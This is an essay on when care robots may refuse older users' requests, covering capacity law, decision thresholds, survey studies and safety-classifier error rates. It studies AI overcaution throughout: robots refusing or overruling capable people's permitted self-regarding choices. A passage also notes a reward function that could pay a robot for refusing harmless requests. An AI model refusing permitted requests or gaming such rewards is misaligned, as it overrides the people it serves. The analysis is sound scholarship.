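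Suppose the drink she has chosen is worth 10 to her, and the effort of fetching it herself takes away 1. (The numbers in this section are illustrative.) If she can walk, the robot's refusal loses her 1. If she can't, and there is one chance in five that somebody else will bring the drink that evening, she loses 8. K, the loss from a refusal, is therefore eight times as large when she can't walk. That is a reason for the robot to refuse her less readily, though designers may be tempted to make it stricter with frailer people.

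The refusal also does nothing to protect the woman who can walk, because she pours the whisky herself. The rule therefore controls only the person who depends on the robot.

A human carer who refuses to pour a drink may be acting on her own conscience, and she has autonomy too. Today's care robots have no conscience to protect, so someone else's interests must justify a robot's refusal.

Sorell and Draper apply the same reasoning to information. People discover their limits partly by trying things unobserved, so a robot should not normally report on its user to outsiders. If the user misses a tablet, the system might alert her and leave her to decide, whereas Anderson and Anderson's robot would sometimes notify a nurse. She may even be entitled to decide that a fall she can cope with is not an emergency, but Sorell and Draper accept that a robot should occasionally report a fall against her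 wishes.

### The right to decide unwisely

All this applies to people who can make their own decisions. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs who counts as one of them. It has five principles:

1. Everyone has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise.
2. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help have failed.
3. An unwise decision does not by itself show a lack of capacity.
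4. Anything done for a person who lacks capacity must be in that person's best interests.
5. Before acting, people must consider whether something less restrictive would do.

To have capacity, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. Derby City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains that assessors judge capacity for a specific decision at a particular time. Gloucestershire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *Simple guides Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives the example of someone who can't decide a complex financial question but can decide what to buy at the local shop. A robot therefore can't tell from a dementia diagnosis whether its user is able to decide whether to eat a biscuit.

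A 2020 case shows how unwise a choice the law can tolerate. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *London Borough of Tower Hamlets v PB* (2020), a barristers' summary, PB was a 52-year-old man with alcohol-related brain damage who lived in supported housing under a care plan meant to keep him from alcohol. He wanted to stay there and drink in moderation, but when staff let him try, he came back drunk several times and abused them. A psychiatrist first found that PB had capacity to decide about his home and care, but later concluded that he did not, because he could not appreciate that he had no control over his drinking.

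In *London Borough of Tower Hamlets v PB* (2020), Mr Justice Hayden disagreed with the second opinion, writing that "misguided paternalism has no place in the Court of Protection." PB understood that he could lose his placement and die if he drank heavily. His hope of moderation was unrealistic, but he had reasoned his way to it. A person who is able to weigh a fact may still choose to disregard it, as many smokers do.

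Disability-rights law goes further. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities guarantees disabled people equal recognition before the law. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN committee that monitors the convention distinguishes mental capacity, a person's decision-making skills, from legal capacity, the right to hold and exercise rights. The committee holds that poor decision-making skills never justify taking away a person's legal capacity. It says states should support people in making decisions and protect them from abuse in ways that respect their right "to take risks and make mistakes".

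The committee also rejects the best-interests standard for adults. It says that if significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences. Milli and colleagues' robot similarly infers a person's preferences, but it does so even when she has just said what she wants. Few states meet the committee's standard, and the International Disability Alliance (2025) records that the committee was still telling governments in 2025 to abolish every form of substituted decision-making.

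### Capacity as a hidden state

The English approach translates fairly easily into a decision model. Let c be 1 if the person has capacity for this decision now, and 0 if not. The robot can't observe c, so it holds a belief q, the probability that c is 1. It then applies three rules in order:

1. If carrying out the instruction would probably do serious harm to somebody else, the robot may refuse.
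2. Otherwise, if the person has capacity, it carries out the instruction, with a warning if one is needed.
3. If the person lacks capacity, it follows any advance instruction that covers the case. If there is none, it takes the least restrictive course that serves the person.

The second rule covers self-regarding instructions, which mainly affect the person who gives them. Under this rule, harm to a capable person has no weight at all. It matters only because the robot may be wrong about c. Let D be the expected harm to the person from complying, and let K be the wrong done by overruling someone who has capacity. Complying loses D if the person lacks capacity, and refusing loses K if the person has it. The robot should comply when (1 − q)D ≤ qK, which gives

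comply when q ≥ D / (D + K).

Under the principle about unwise decisions, a foolish request must not by itself lower q, so the robot has to treat such a request as equally likely from people with and without capacity.

The formula should worry an anti-paternalist because the worse the outcome looks to the designer, the surer the robot must be that the person can decide. With K = 4, q must be at least 0.6 when D is 6, and at least 0.9 when D is 36. Concern for welfare therefore re-enters indirectly. Hayden warned that the wish to do what is best for someone should never influence the criteria for capacity. The formula changes only how certain the robot must be, not the criteria themselves, but a resident whose requests the robot keeps refusing may not see the difference.

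If a designer fixed the threshold at 0.5 for every request, a lifting robot that was 51% sure a man's wish was competent would obey his instruction to drop him from a high balcony. Sorell and Draper, who take this case from earlier writers, think the robot should not comply even if the wish is competent, because it could not normally know this. The most defensible version probably uses a fixed threshold for ordinary risks and a much higher one for immediate death.

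### A second whisky

Suppose an 80-year-old man who can't leave his chair without help asks his robot for a second whisky. His tablets make a fall more likely if he drinks. If D is 6 and K is 4, the threshold is 0.6.

On an ordinary evening he is alert, he has discussed the tablets with his doctor, and q is 0.95. The expected loss is 0.3 for complying and 3.8 for refusing, so the robot mentions the tablets and pours. A robot that ignored capacity and weighed his health against his autonomy would compare 6 with 4 and refuse, even if it were certain that he knew what he was doing.

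On another evening he has just woken up and calls the robot by his late wife's name, so q falls to 0.5. Under the Act's second principle, the robot should help him decide before anyone concludes that he can't. It turns off the television, waits until he is properly awake, and asks what might happen if he drinks with his tablets. Suppose 90% of people with capacity and 30% of people without it would answer correctly. A correct answer raises q to 0.75, and the robot pours the drink. A wrong answer lowers q to about 0.13, and the robot calls a carer. The question must test whether he understands the risk, not whether he accepts the robot's advice, so "I might fall over, and I don't care" counts as a correct answer.

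When capacity fluctuates, an assessment becomes less reliable over time. Suppose q is 0.95 at four o'clock, and in each hour after that he has a 20% chance of becoming confused if he is clear and a 10% chance of becoming clear if he is confused. Without new evidence, q falls to 0.77 at five, 0.64 at six and 0.54 at seven. By seven, the robot can't rely on the four o'clock assessment, so it has to check again.

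While he is lucid, he can also give the robot instructions for times when he is confused. One afternoon he tells it never to bring him more than two glasses in an evening, whatever he says later. The model has to store this instruction as part of the state, or the robot will have no record of it. If he asks for a third glass while confused, the robot follows his earlier instruction by refusing.

The harder case is when he asks for the third glass with a clear head. People are normally free to change their minds, but he gave the instruction because he expected to change his. The UN committee says that the person should decide when an advance directive starts and stops applying, and that this should not depend on a capacity assessment. He could therefore make the limit apply after nine o'clock, which the robot can check with a clock, and allow himself to cancel it only before six. He would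 then have chosen to be bound even on an evening with friends when his head is clear.

English law would give his afternoon instruction some weight as well. *From best interests to better interests* notes that people deciding for someone in his best interests must still consider his wishes, feelings, beliefs and values.

### A robot as moral avatar

In these examples a designer chose K and D. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn would rather the user chose them. In *Machine Ethics in Care* (2024), she criticises Anderson and Anderson for leaving such judgments to ethicists. In one of her examples, a patient refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons and understands the fairly mild complications that may follow. Accepting his decision scores +2 for autonomy, −1 for avoiding harm and −1 for doing good. Continuing to press him scores −1, +1 and +1 respectively. The unweighted totals are 0 and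 1, which favours pressing him, but the ethicists may decide otherwise.

Misselhorn replies that careful, reasonable people weigh values differently, so experts have no authority to settle a question that mainly affects him. She doesn't think it helps to add public opinion to the experts' views, as the Andersons have since tried to do, because a majority can be paternalistic too.

She proposes that a care robot act as its user's "moral avatar", an extension of the user's own moral character. Designers would first interview older people to find out which values matter to them in care. They would then write scenarios in which those values conflict and ask the user, for example, how soon the robot should intervene if the user hasn't moved for a while, or whether it should send medical readings to a hospital. The robot would build a value profile from the user's answers, apply it to new situations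 and keep revising it. The user could override the robot's decisions at any time.

Ramanayake and Nallur's adjustable robot also has a profile, but whoever sets up the robot chooses it. An avatar trained by the woman in the bathroom would wait longer at the door if she ranked privacy above safety. Misselhorn thinks such an avatar might protect her autonomy better than relatives or human carers, who may impose their own values. Learning from explicit scenarios also avoids the surveillance needed to infer her values from her behavior.

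A follower of Kant might object that people give up part of their autonomy when they delegate moral decisions to a machine. Misselhorn answers that the avatar decides only where the user can't, and that training it exercises the user's own moral judgment. She also considers a robot under the user's direct remote control. It would leave every decision to the user, but it couldn't remind them to take a tablet they were about to forget.

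Some writers on care reject the whole aim because they think that people who prize their independence misunderstand care, which always involves dependence and vulnerability. Misselhorn finds this patronising, though she agrees that nobody should have to use such a robot and that it must not leave people isolated. Sparrow, in *Robots in aged care*, worries instead that we fail to respect older people when designers' choices shape their options. The avatar is open to this criticism because its designers still write the scenarios. Interviewing users first reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

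A profile could also become a new excuse for refusing. Suppose the man in the chair put health first during training and now wants a second whisky. A robot that refused because of his own stated values would still be overruling him. Misselhorn's override prevents this, but it also means that the profile cannot outweigh a clear instruction. The avatar is therefore useful mainly when the robot has no instruction to follow, which is most of the day.

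Misselhorn limits the proposal to people without cognitive impairment, so it doesn't directly help when someone's capacity is in doubt. A profile made while a person was clearly capable might later serve as evidence of her will and preferences. But Misselhorn stresses that people weigh values differently at different stages of life, in ways they can't easily foresee, so an old profile might no longer reflect the user's values.

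### Addiction

PB's case partly answers the objection that an addict's request isn't really his own. If long-term drinking has left someone unable to understand or weigh the risks, he lacks capacity and the third rule applies; otherwise his decision is merely unwise. The boundary is not settled, though. Harrop-Griffiths (2020), in *Alcohol and capacity*, says one question the case raises is whether alcohol dependence is itself an impairment of the mind or brain under the Act.

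PB's case was also easier than most because, as 39 Essex Chambers point out, he was happy to stay where he was, so the ruling changed little in practice. In many other cases, a finding of capacity leaves public bodies watching a vulnerable person destroy himself. A robot that followed such a person's instructions would contribute to the harm, for example by pouring his drinks.

Jenkins and Draper (2015) conclude that carers can limit an older person's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. An anti-paternalist can accept this when the drinker set the limit himself, as with the two glasses. If somebody else sets it, the argument could justify almost any restriction, since nearly everything unhealthy threatens a person's future choices. An addict who can recite every danger but cannot stop is a hard case for this view, and a robot couldn't identify him by asking about tablets.

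### Dementia

Mill allowed that we may hold back a man about to step onto a broken bridge if there is no time to warn him, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. The resident who asks a robot to unlock the front door so that she can collect her children, who grew up long ago, is in a similar position. Stopping her overrules a mistake about the facts rather than a choice about how to live, so an anti-paternalist can agree that the robot should call a carer.

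A person's views still matter if she lacks capacity. In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*, its 2014 decision on when care arrangements deprive someone of liberty. Under the new judgment, excerpted in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026), someone who can't legally decide where to live may still validly consent to her living arrangements if she has a basic understanding of her situation and shows that she accepts it. Nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt.

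The ruling gives weight to what she says, but it also makes it easier to treat contentment as permission. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* (2026) reports that three charities called it "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". A care robot could make the same mistake. After enough refusals, a resident may stop asking, and a robot that learns from her behavior could conclude that she now agrees. The Department of Health and Social Care warns in its guidance on the judgment (2026) that compliance does not automatically mean consent. It tells practitioners to watch for sedating medication, fear of consequences, perceived pressure and a wish not to be a burden. A designer could follow this advice by not counting a resident's silence after a refusal as evidence of what she wants.

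### Relatives, staff and other residents

A daughter might tell the robot to stop bringing her father whisky. Under the rules above, her instruction has no authority over his self-regarding choices, though it may prompt the robot to check what he understands. Sorell and Draper accept that carers may have a right to know some things and veto some decisions, but they put the burden of proof on the carers.

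A resident can also give an instruction under pressure from someone else, as when a nephew stands beside her while she tells the robot to fetch her bank card. The UN committee lists fear, aggression, threats, deception and manipulation as signs of undue influence. To account for this, the model needs a second hidden variable for whether the instruction is really hers. The robot could offer to fetch the card later and ask her again when she is alone.

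Harm to staff falls under the first rule. If a man like PB abuses carers when he is drunk, a robot may refuse him a drink for their sake. That reason doesn't apply to a man who drinks quietly, so the robot should bring him whisky, however bad it is for his liver. The robot may also refuse to help Mohammed smoke if the smoke would reach a roommate with asthma.

But almost everything people do to themselves affects somebody. A fall, for example, makes work for carers. Sorell and Draper consider the suggestion that an older person's authority should shrink as the burden on others grows. They are not persuaded, partly because their robot is meant for people with only moderate disabilities. That reply is weaker in a nursing home where residents need help with everything. A designer would need to limit the first rule to serious harm to particular people and say how likely that harm must be, for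 example one chance in twenty. Courts face a related problem with restrictions that mainly protect others. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deprivation of liberty and public protection post-AGNI* (2026) discusses one such case from October 2026.

### Should a robot judge capacity at all?

The UN committee rejects tests of mental capacity for two reasons. People apply them in a discriminatory way, and the tests depend on an assessor being able to judge accurately how another person's mind works. Both reasons are even stronger for robots. A care company might well test the capacity of every older customer who asks for a drink, even though hotels don't test their guests before they open the minibar.

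Even a good detector of incapacity can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 5% of requests come from people who lack capacity for the decision, and a robot classifies 90% of each group correctly. Out of 1,000 requests, it will flag 45 from people who lack capacity and 95 from people who have it. If it refuses every request it flags, about two-thirds of its refusals will overrule someone who was able to decide.

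A robot that did not judge capacity at all would avoid these errors, but it would also pour whisky for a man who has become delirious overnight from an infection and doesn't know where he is. The best compromise is probably to let the robot notice signs of confusion but not decide whether the person has capacity. It would presume capacity, follow the person's advance instructions, and treat the signs as a reason to ask a question or call someone qualified to assess him. The wait matters very little if a carer arrives in ten minutes, but it amounts to a refusal if nobody is on duty until morning.

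## What people think a care robot should do, and how they react to refusal

People like the man who wants whisky should have some say in whether a robot may make them wait until morning for it. Researchers have put similar questions to care-home residents, carers and a few thousand members of the public. Most of these studies ask participants to read a vignette, a short story about a robot, and judge what the robot does.

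Disobedience in this research covers two different situations. In one, a doctor orders the robot to do something to a patient, and the robot disobeys because the patient objects. In the other, the patient gives the order, and the robot disobeys to protect the patient's health. Someone who thinks patients should decide for themselves will approve of the first and object to the second. A finding that people approve of disobedience is therefore hard to interpret unless we know whose order the robot disobeyed.

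### A doctor's order and an unwilling patient

Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2023), in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, studied disobedience to a doctor. They first interviewed 30 residents, aged 69 to 97, in nine care homes in southern Finland. An anthropologist read each resident a story in which a robot nurse medicates an unwilling patient by force. Most reacted with aversion or fear, and many focused so much on the patient's loss of control that they forgot the nurse was a robot. A few of the residents who needed the most care reacted a little less strongly and supposed they would get used to anything.

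Some residents thought a human nurse would have been worse, because a person would know what she was doing. Many others said the patient could at least ask a human nurse for her reasons. The residents heard only the version in which the robot used force, so none of them judged a robot that left the patient alone.

Four experiments with different participants filled that gap. Each participant read one version of a story set in 2035, in which a chief physician tells a nurse that a patient in compulsory treatment must take some medicine. The patient refuses. The nurse, who is human in some versions and a robot in others, knows that the medicine is not absolutely necessary, and either forces the patient to take it or disobeys the physician. Participants then rated the nurse's conduct on ten items, such as whether it was morally right, on a scale from 1 to 7.

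| Participants | What else varied | How much lower the robot scored than the human for using force |
|---|---|---|
| 135 visitors to a library in Espoo | Nothing | 0.97 |
| 981 people recruited online | Whether the nurse was competent | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if not |
| 268 visitors to a library in Helsinki | Whether the patient was dead the next day, for unrelated reasons | 0.56 if alive, 0.70 if dead |
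| 500 people recruited online | Whether the physician was a human or an AI | Lower with both |

(The paper gives a total of 2,150 participants, but these samples add up to 1,884.)

Robot and human nurses generally scored about the same when they left the patient alone. In all four experiments, participants on average preferred leaving the patient alone to using force, but there were exceptions. They rated an incompetent human nurse higher for obeying the physician than for disobeying. In an extra study of 403 people recruited through Finnish student unions, ratings for forcing the patient and leaving the patient alone did not differ significantly overall.

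Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey orders for the sake of principles such as personal autonomy. The robot that participants approved of did what the patient wanted, so the result, if anything, favours a robot that obeys the resident over one that refuses, for example, to pour their whisky.

The story also makes the choice easier than many real ones. Leaving the patient alone does little harm because the drug isn't essential, so the ratings don't measure how much harm people would accept for the sake of autonomy. The robot also can't obey the physician without using force, so a participant could object to the force and have no opinion about obedience. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply prefer humane treatment.

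### Overruling the patient without force

An online experiment published in 2023 adapted the same story, removing the use of force and making the patient the person whose wishes the robot may overrule. Its 524 participants, mostly Brazilian and Portuguese, read about a woman with no cognitive problems who receives care at home and refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. A nurse or a nursing robot explains why she should take it, then either respects her decision or tells her that she will have to take it anyway.

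| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Respected her refusal | Did not accept her refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptability | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

Participants thought it more acceptable for a nurse to respect a patient's refusal than to insist on the medicine, whether the nurse was a human or a robot. A nurse who respected the refusal seemed much warmer, but slightly less competent and trustworthy. The difference in trustworthiness depended on the nurse's argument. When the nurse had talked about the benefits of the medicine, participants rated the nurse's trustworthiness at 5.54 for insisting and 5.01 for giving way. When the nurse had talked about the harm of going without it, there was no difference.

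This makes it harder to set K, the cost that a decision model assigns to refusing, because K is supposed to include lost trust. From these figures, a designer who measured only trust would conclude that overruling the patient had a slightly negative cost, while one who measured approval or warmth would conclude that it was costly. "Trustworthiness" here also means only that a character in a story seemed reliable, sincere and honest, and the woman who had to swallow the medicine might have given a different score.

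The researchers recruited participants through social networks and acquaintances. Most were women, most had a degree, and only 11.5% had ever needed such care themselves.

An earlier American survey was meant to turn opinions of this sort into rules for a robot. Its 223 participants read about Annie, who refuses a medicine that would prevent an illness. They saw eight versions, with illnesses ranging from very mild to acute schizophrenia, and marked which of twelve responses they would permit. Six responses intruded on Annie's privacy, for example by telling her doctor, and the other six limited her autonomy to some degree, from repeating the request to restraining her.

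The researchers looked for responses that nearly everyone accepted or rejected, and arrived at five rules:

1. Always repeat the request.
2. Never restrain the patient.
3. If the refusal would lead to acute schizophrenia, do something.
4. If the illness is severe, record the refusal and tell a doctor or someone the patient trusts.
5. If the illness is less severe, never constrain the patient's autonomy.

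(The fifth rule sits oddly with the first unless repeating a request leaves autonomy intact, which is what the participants thought.)

For about half of the combinations of illness and response, more than three-quarters of the participants agreed. They disagreed most about strong measures for serious illnesses and about small intrusions on privacy for mild ones. A designer could adopt the five rules with some confidence, but would still not know, for example, whether the robot may limit what Annie does when her health is in real danger.

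Participants permitted more as the illness became worse, possibly because they weighed harm against autonomy. That would support models that do the same, and count against the view that harm to a capable person should have no weight. But some participants may have permitted more because they doubted that Annie could decide, since the story didn't specify her decision-making capacity and two of the three worst illnesses were acute schizophrenia and severe depression.

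### Drinks, junk food and who owns the robot

The patient does not ask for anything harmful in any of these studies. The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, ran a poll about harmful requests, and 325 people responded. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) describes the two cases. Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic, is too ill to fetch things for herself. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she tells her robot to bring her a drink. Jack, who is 42 and severely obese, has lost the use of his right side after a stroke. His doctor has advised a healthy diet, but he tells his robot to bring him junk food.

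More than three-quarters of poll respondents thought the robot should comply at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else owned it. Almost half of those who said the patient's own robot should always comply said someone else's robot should never comply. Yet respondents split evenly when asked directly whether ownership should matter.

The question came partly from an earlier poll about driverless cars. The Open Roboethics initiative's *Should ownership influence decision making of a care robot?* explains that some voters in that poll had argued that a car they had bought should protect them. This argument doesn't apply well to Emma, because the drink does the same damage to her liver whoever paid for the robot. If designers followed the care robot poll, a woman who could afford her own robot would get her drink more often than a woman in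 a care home, where the home would usually own the robot.

A better reason may be that respondents assumed Emma had accepted the terms on which the hospital presumably lent her the robot to monitor her health. The poll can't settle this. Robohub gives no sampling method, and people who answer a poll by a robot-ethics group are unlikely to be typical of people in general. "At least some of the time" is also vague, since it could mean that the robot brings Emma a drink every evening or once a year.

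### Older people and their carers

In *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?* (2016), Bedaf, Draper and colleagues put that question to people who might live or work with such a robot. They held 21 focus groups in the Netherlands, France and the UK with 55 older people, 30 informal carers such as relatives, and 37 professional carers.

The groups discussed whether a robot should refuse to fetch water for Marie so that she gets up. Marie is 78 and has leg ulcers that will heal faster if she walks. Her nurse wants her to go to the kitchen with the robot, but she dislikes walking and sends it alone.

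Most of the older participants thought Marie should stay in control, and some said the robot should never refuse. One insisted that any adult has a right not to do as she is told, "and not to put up with being nagged at". Some also feared, as did informal carers, that Marie would stay in her chair and become dehydrated. The refusal could then damage the health it was meant to improve, so a designer who counted only Marie's loss of control would set K too low.

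Professional carers mostly agreed that Marie should decide, though some could imagine refusals for safety. A few worried that the robot might comply too readily, because they had seen clients stop doing things for themselves once somebody else would do them. If the robot fetches Marie's water for a year, she may become unable to reach the kitchen herself. A model that treats each request separately will not capture this harm, since no single delivery does measurable damage.

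Many participants assumed that Marie had agreed to have the robot, and thought she ought to cooperate with it. Some would have taken the robot away from a person who ignored its advice. Bedaf and colleagues point out that this is hard to reconcile with the belief that the user should always be in control. The two views are compatible if Marie agreed that the robot could refuse her, like the man who told his robot to stop at two glasses, but they conflict if she merely accepted whatever terms came with the robot.

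The older participants were supposed to live at home and have no cognitive decline, and most of those outside one British site had already taken part in the project developing the robot. Their views are better evidence of what independent older people want than an internet poll would be, but we can learn little from them about people with dementia.

### Good manners, poker and falls

*Using Robots to Modify Demanding or Impolite Behavior of Older People* (Draper and Sorell, 2014) reports the same groups' views on a different refusal. Nina, who is 70, has been irritable since a stroke. She shouts at her daughter, and two cleaners have refused to keep working for her. Her robot withholds help until she says please.

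Some participants approved, because a politer Nina might keep her cleaners and see more of her daughter. Others saw no point in protecting a machine from rudeness, and a few thought the robot might be a safe target for her anger. Others objected to a robot treating a woman of seventy like a naughty child. Some worried that the robot would mistake an urgent call for help for a rude one. Draper and Sorell think the programming may be acceptable as part of rehabilitation, provided the person has consented.

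The groups also discussed conflicts between older people and their families. Frank, 89, has one friend he talks to about fishing, and his daughter wants the robot to encourage him to join an online fishing forum. Louis, 75, plays poker through his robot and won't let it tell his family when he falls. His daughters-in-law want the poker blocked and the alerts switched on.

Participants usually looked for a compromise, such as letting Frank try the forum once. If compromise failed, the older participants tended to think that the older person's wishes should prevail, while professional carers were less willing to defer to them. Many participants doubted that a robot could persuade people and wanted a person to do it instead. Their doubt is a problem for Mirsky and Stone's framework, in which the robot tries to settle a conflict by talking before it disobeys.

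Participants did not think relatives could stop Louis from gambling to protect their inheritance. But the predominant view in every group was that the robot should call for help if he fell, even if he had told it not to. They would first give him time to get up, perhaps ten minutes. Calling for help overrides his instruction and takes away his privacy, but he still gets everything else he asked for, which he would not if the robot refused to fetch water. A model should therefore assign a separate penalty to alerting someone, rather than treat every deviation as equally bad.

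These views fit Sorell and Draper's ranking of values, in which autonomy normally comes first. The participants hadn't seen the ranking, which makes the match more impressive. But the two philosophers helped design the study around conflicts between their six values and then coded the transcripts partly by looking for those values, so some agreement was likely.

### How the robot says no

The wording of a refusal also changes how people judge it. In *When Robots Say No*, participants rated the robot's possible replies to the order to lift an overloaded crate. They found the constructive refusal, which offered a dolly, the safest and most trustworthy. The empathic refusal, in which the robot said it was worried, scored highest for empathy. In the painkiller example, a constructive refusal would offer to bring the tablets at ten o'clock, but the resident would still be in pain until then, whereas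 the supervisor loses nothing if the crate is moved by dolly.

A robot can also be too stern or too mild. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (2022) discusses how robots should respond when people break moral norms. It cites an experiment by Jackson, Wen and Williams, who found that people thought less of a robot if the harshness of its response didn't match the seriousness of the violation. By that standard, a mild apology would be the wrong answer to a resident who ordered the robot to hit her neighbour. A man who asks for a second whisky hasn't done anything wrong, so the robot should give him information about his tablets without reproaching him.

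People who live with a robot will also remember its earlier refusals. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured trust from 0 to 100 as a robot succeeded and failed at tasks. Older participants' trust rose only modestly after a success and fell sharply after a failure. The robot did not refuse anything, so the result may not apply to refusals. But a resident who gets no explanation can't easily tell a refusal from a fault. If she treats it as a fault, the robot may need several successes to regain her trust.

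The simulation in *When Robots Say No* represents these effects with numbers that the researchers fitted to their participants' ratings. Simulated trust rises after a safe outcome or an explained refusal, falls after an accident, and otherwise fades a little at each step. A blunt refusal doesn't lower trust directly. It lowers the person's mood. Trust and mood then feed into the level of risk at which the robot refuses:

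τ = τ₀ + c₁(1 − trust) + c₂(1 − mood)

According to the paper, low trust or a bad mood raises τ and makes the robot readier to refuse. But one of the paper's rule-based policies refuses when the estimated risk is above a fixed threshold. If the robot uses τ in the same way, the formula contradicts the explanation, because a higher τ makes the robot readier to comply. It would then give in more easily to a resident who is upset, much as the curtain rule does. If the explanation is right, the robot instead becomes stricter with her, and each refusal could worsen her mood and make the next refusal more likely.

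### Judging a story and living with a robot

A reader of a vignette knows things that neither a robot nor a resident can be sure of, for example that the drug is not essential. The reader also judges a single moment and has nothing at stake. A resident who is refused may stop asking, send a visitor instead or unplug the robot, and a rating from 1 to 7 does not predict any of this. To learn how residents respond, researchers would have to let people live with a robot that sometimes refuses and record what they do after each refusal.

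Convenience samples consist of whoever is easy to recruit, so collecting more answers from the same sort of people makes an average more precise but no more representative. The average can also be wrong in an unexpected direction, because older people may view robots less negatively than younger people do. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026), people with an average age of 75.8 who were guided by a humanoid robot scored 2.54 on a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots, compared with 3.53 for an earlier sample with an average age of 24.7, probably students. Similarly, some of the carers who spoke to Bedaf and colleagues expected older people to resist the technology more than the older participants did.

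That comparison also has weaknesses, because the older group was mostly women and everyone in it had agreed to walk with a robot. The people who would depend most on a care robot are also the hardest to recruit. The frailest Finnish residents objected less to forced medication, perhaps because they minded it less, or perhaps because they had given up expecting a choice. A designer who took their answers at face value would give the lowest K to the people who need the robot most.

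### Putting a number on a refusal

A decision model can't use acceptability ratings directly. People rated respecting the patient's refusal 0.62 points more acceptable than overruling it, but nobody knows how many points on that scale would match the harm of a broken hip. It would be more useful to ask people how likely harm must be before they would want the robot to refuse. In the threshold rule from the first section, with B = 1 and H = 19, the robot complies up to a risk of (1 + K)/20. Someone who would accept a refusal only above a 30% risk, for example, has a K of 5.

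The studies also suggest that K should vary with the situation. It should usually be higher for overruling a patient than for disobeying a doctor on the patient's behalf. A well-worded explanation should lower K, but never so far that refusing earns a reward. The reward function in *When Robots Say No* subtracts points for each refusal and adds points for explaining it and for an empathic or constructive style. If the additions exceeded the subtraction, the robot could increase its reward by politely refusing a harmless request, unless lost progress on its task or a loss of trust outweighed the difference.

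K might also rise each time the person repeats the request. One respondent to the Robohub poll proposed that the robot refuse once or twice and then obey. If K starts at 1 and rises by 4 after each refusal, the limit on acceptable risk is 10% for the first request, 30% for the second and 50% for the third. A robot that puts the risk at 25% then refuses the first request and obeys the second, roughly as the respondent proposed.

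By the sixth request, however, K is 21, and the robot will do anything it is asked, even if harm is certain. Capping K at 9 would keep the limit at 50%. The cap doesn't help when a resident with dementia asks again because she has forgotten the robot's answer, since the robot would still treat her third request as insistence.

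## Whether the robot knows enough to overrule a person

A refusal protects a resident only if the robot is right about the danger, however carefully a designer chooses K. Because harmful instructions are rare, most of the robot's alarms about them can be false, as can most of its alarms about incapacity.

Suppose a care robot receives 10,000 instructions, 100 of which would do harm, and it flags 95% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. It would flag 95 harmful instructions and 990 harmless ones. If it refused everything it flagged, only about 9% of its refusals would prevent harm, and it would still carry out the five harmful instructions it missed.

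A flag raises the probability of harm from 1% to nearly 9%. That is still below the 10% limit from the first section (B = 1, K = 1, H = 19), so the robot should carry out even the instructions it flags. The exception is when it can call a nurse who knows whether the instruction is harmful, at a loss of 0.5 utility per call. The next table shows the total utilities over all 10,000 instructions.

| What the robot does | Total if each harm loses 19 | Total if each harm loses 99 |
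|---|---|---|
| Obeys everything | 8,000 | 0 |
| Refuses everything it flags | 7,730 | 7,330 |
| Calls the nurse about everything it flags | 9,168 | 8,768 |

Refusing every flagged instruction is worse than blind obedience when the harms are moderate, but much better when they are severe. Calling the nurse is best in both cases. However, she would get 1,085 calls, 990 of them false alarms, and after a few hundred she might reasonably start responding more slowly.

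A designer could instead let the robot refuse only where the stakes are high. Suppose 1,000 of the instructions involve medicine, heat or the front door, and these include 80 of the 100 harmful ones. With the same error rates, the robot would refuse 76 harmful instructions and 92 harmless ones, so about 45% of its refusals would be warranted. It would follow 24 harmful instructions instead of five, but most of the additional ones should cause only minor harm if the designer has chosen the categories well.

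### Error rates of current models

Many new robots use vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such models accept unsafe instructions and how often they reject safe ones. Each of its 1,512 household images comes with one safe and one unsafe instruction. For a living room, for example, the safe instruction is to light a scented candle on the coffee table, and the unsafe one is to put it on the windowsill beside the curtains. On average, 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok-4, caught 30.1% of the unsafe instructions and approved 88.1% of the safe ones.

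If 1% of instructions were harmful, a robot with those averages would catch 30 of the 100 harmful ones and refuse 1,178 harmless ones, so about one refusal in 40 would be warranted. GPT-5.2 caught only 16.8% of the unsafe instructions but rejected only 3.1% of the safe ones. At the same 1% rate, about one in 19 of its refusals would be warranted, but it would miss more of the harmful instructions.

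The models would probably perform better in a home than they did in these tests. Lu and colleagues kept only cases in which neither the instruction nor the scene looks dangerous by itself, and each safe instruction closely resembles a dangerous one. An ordinary request such as "Bring me my glasses" is easier to approve. But Lu and colleagues also discarded hazards that were too mild or unlikely to count as clearly unsafe, and a care robot would have to decide about those too.

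A single accuracy score can hide both errors. In the example above, a robot that never refuses judges 99% of instructions correctly, while the robot that catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones judges only 90% correctly. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) used such a score for Google DeepMind's robot models, measuring how often their safety judgments matched people's on ASIMOV, a safety benchmark the company introduced in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025).

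### Seeing the hazard

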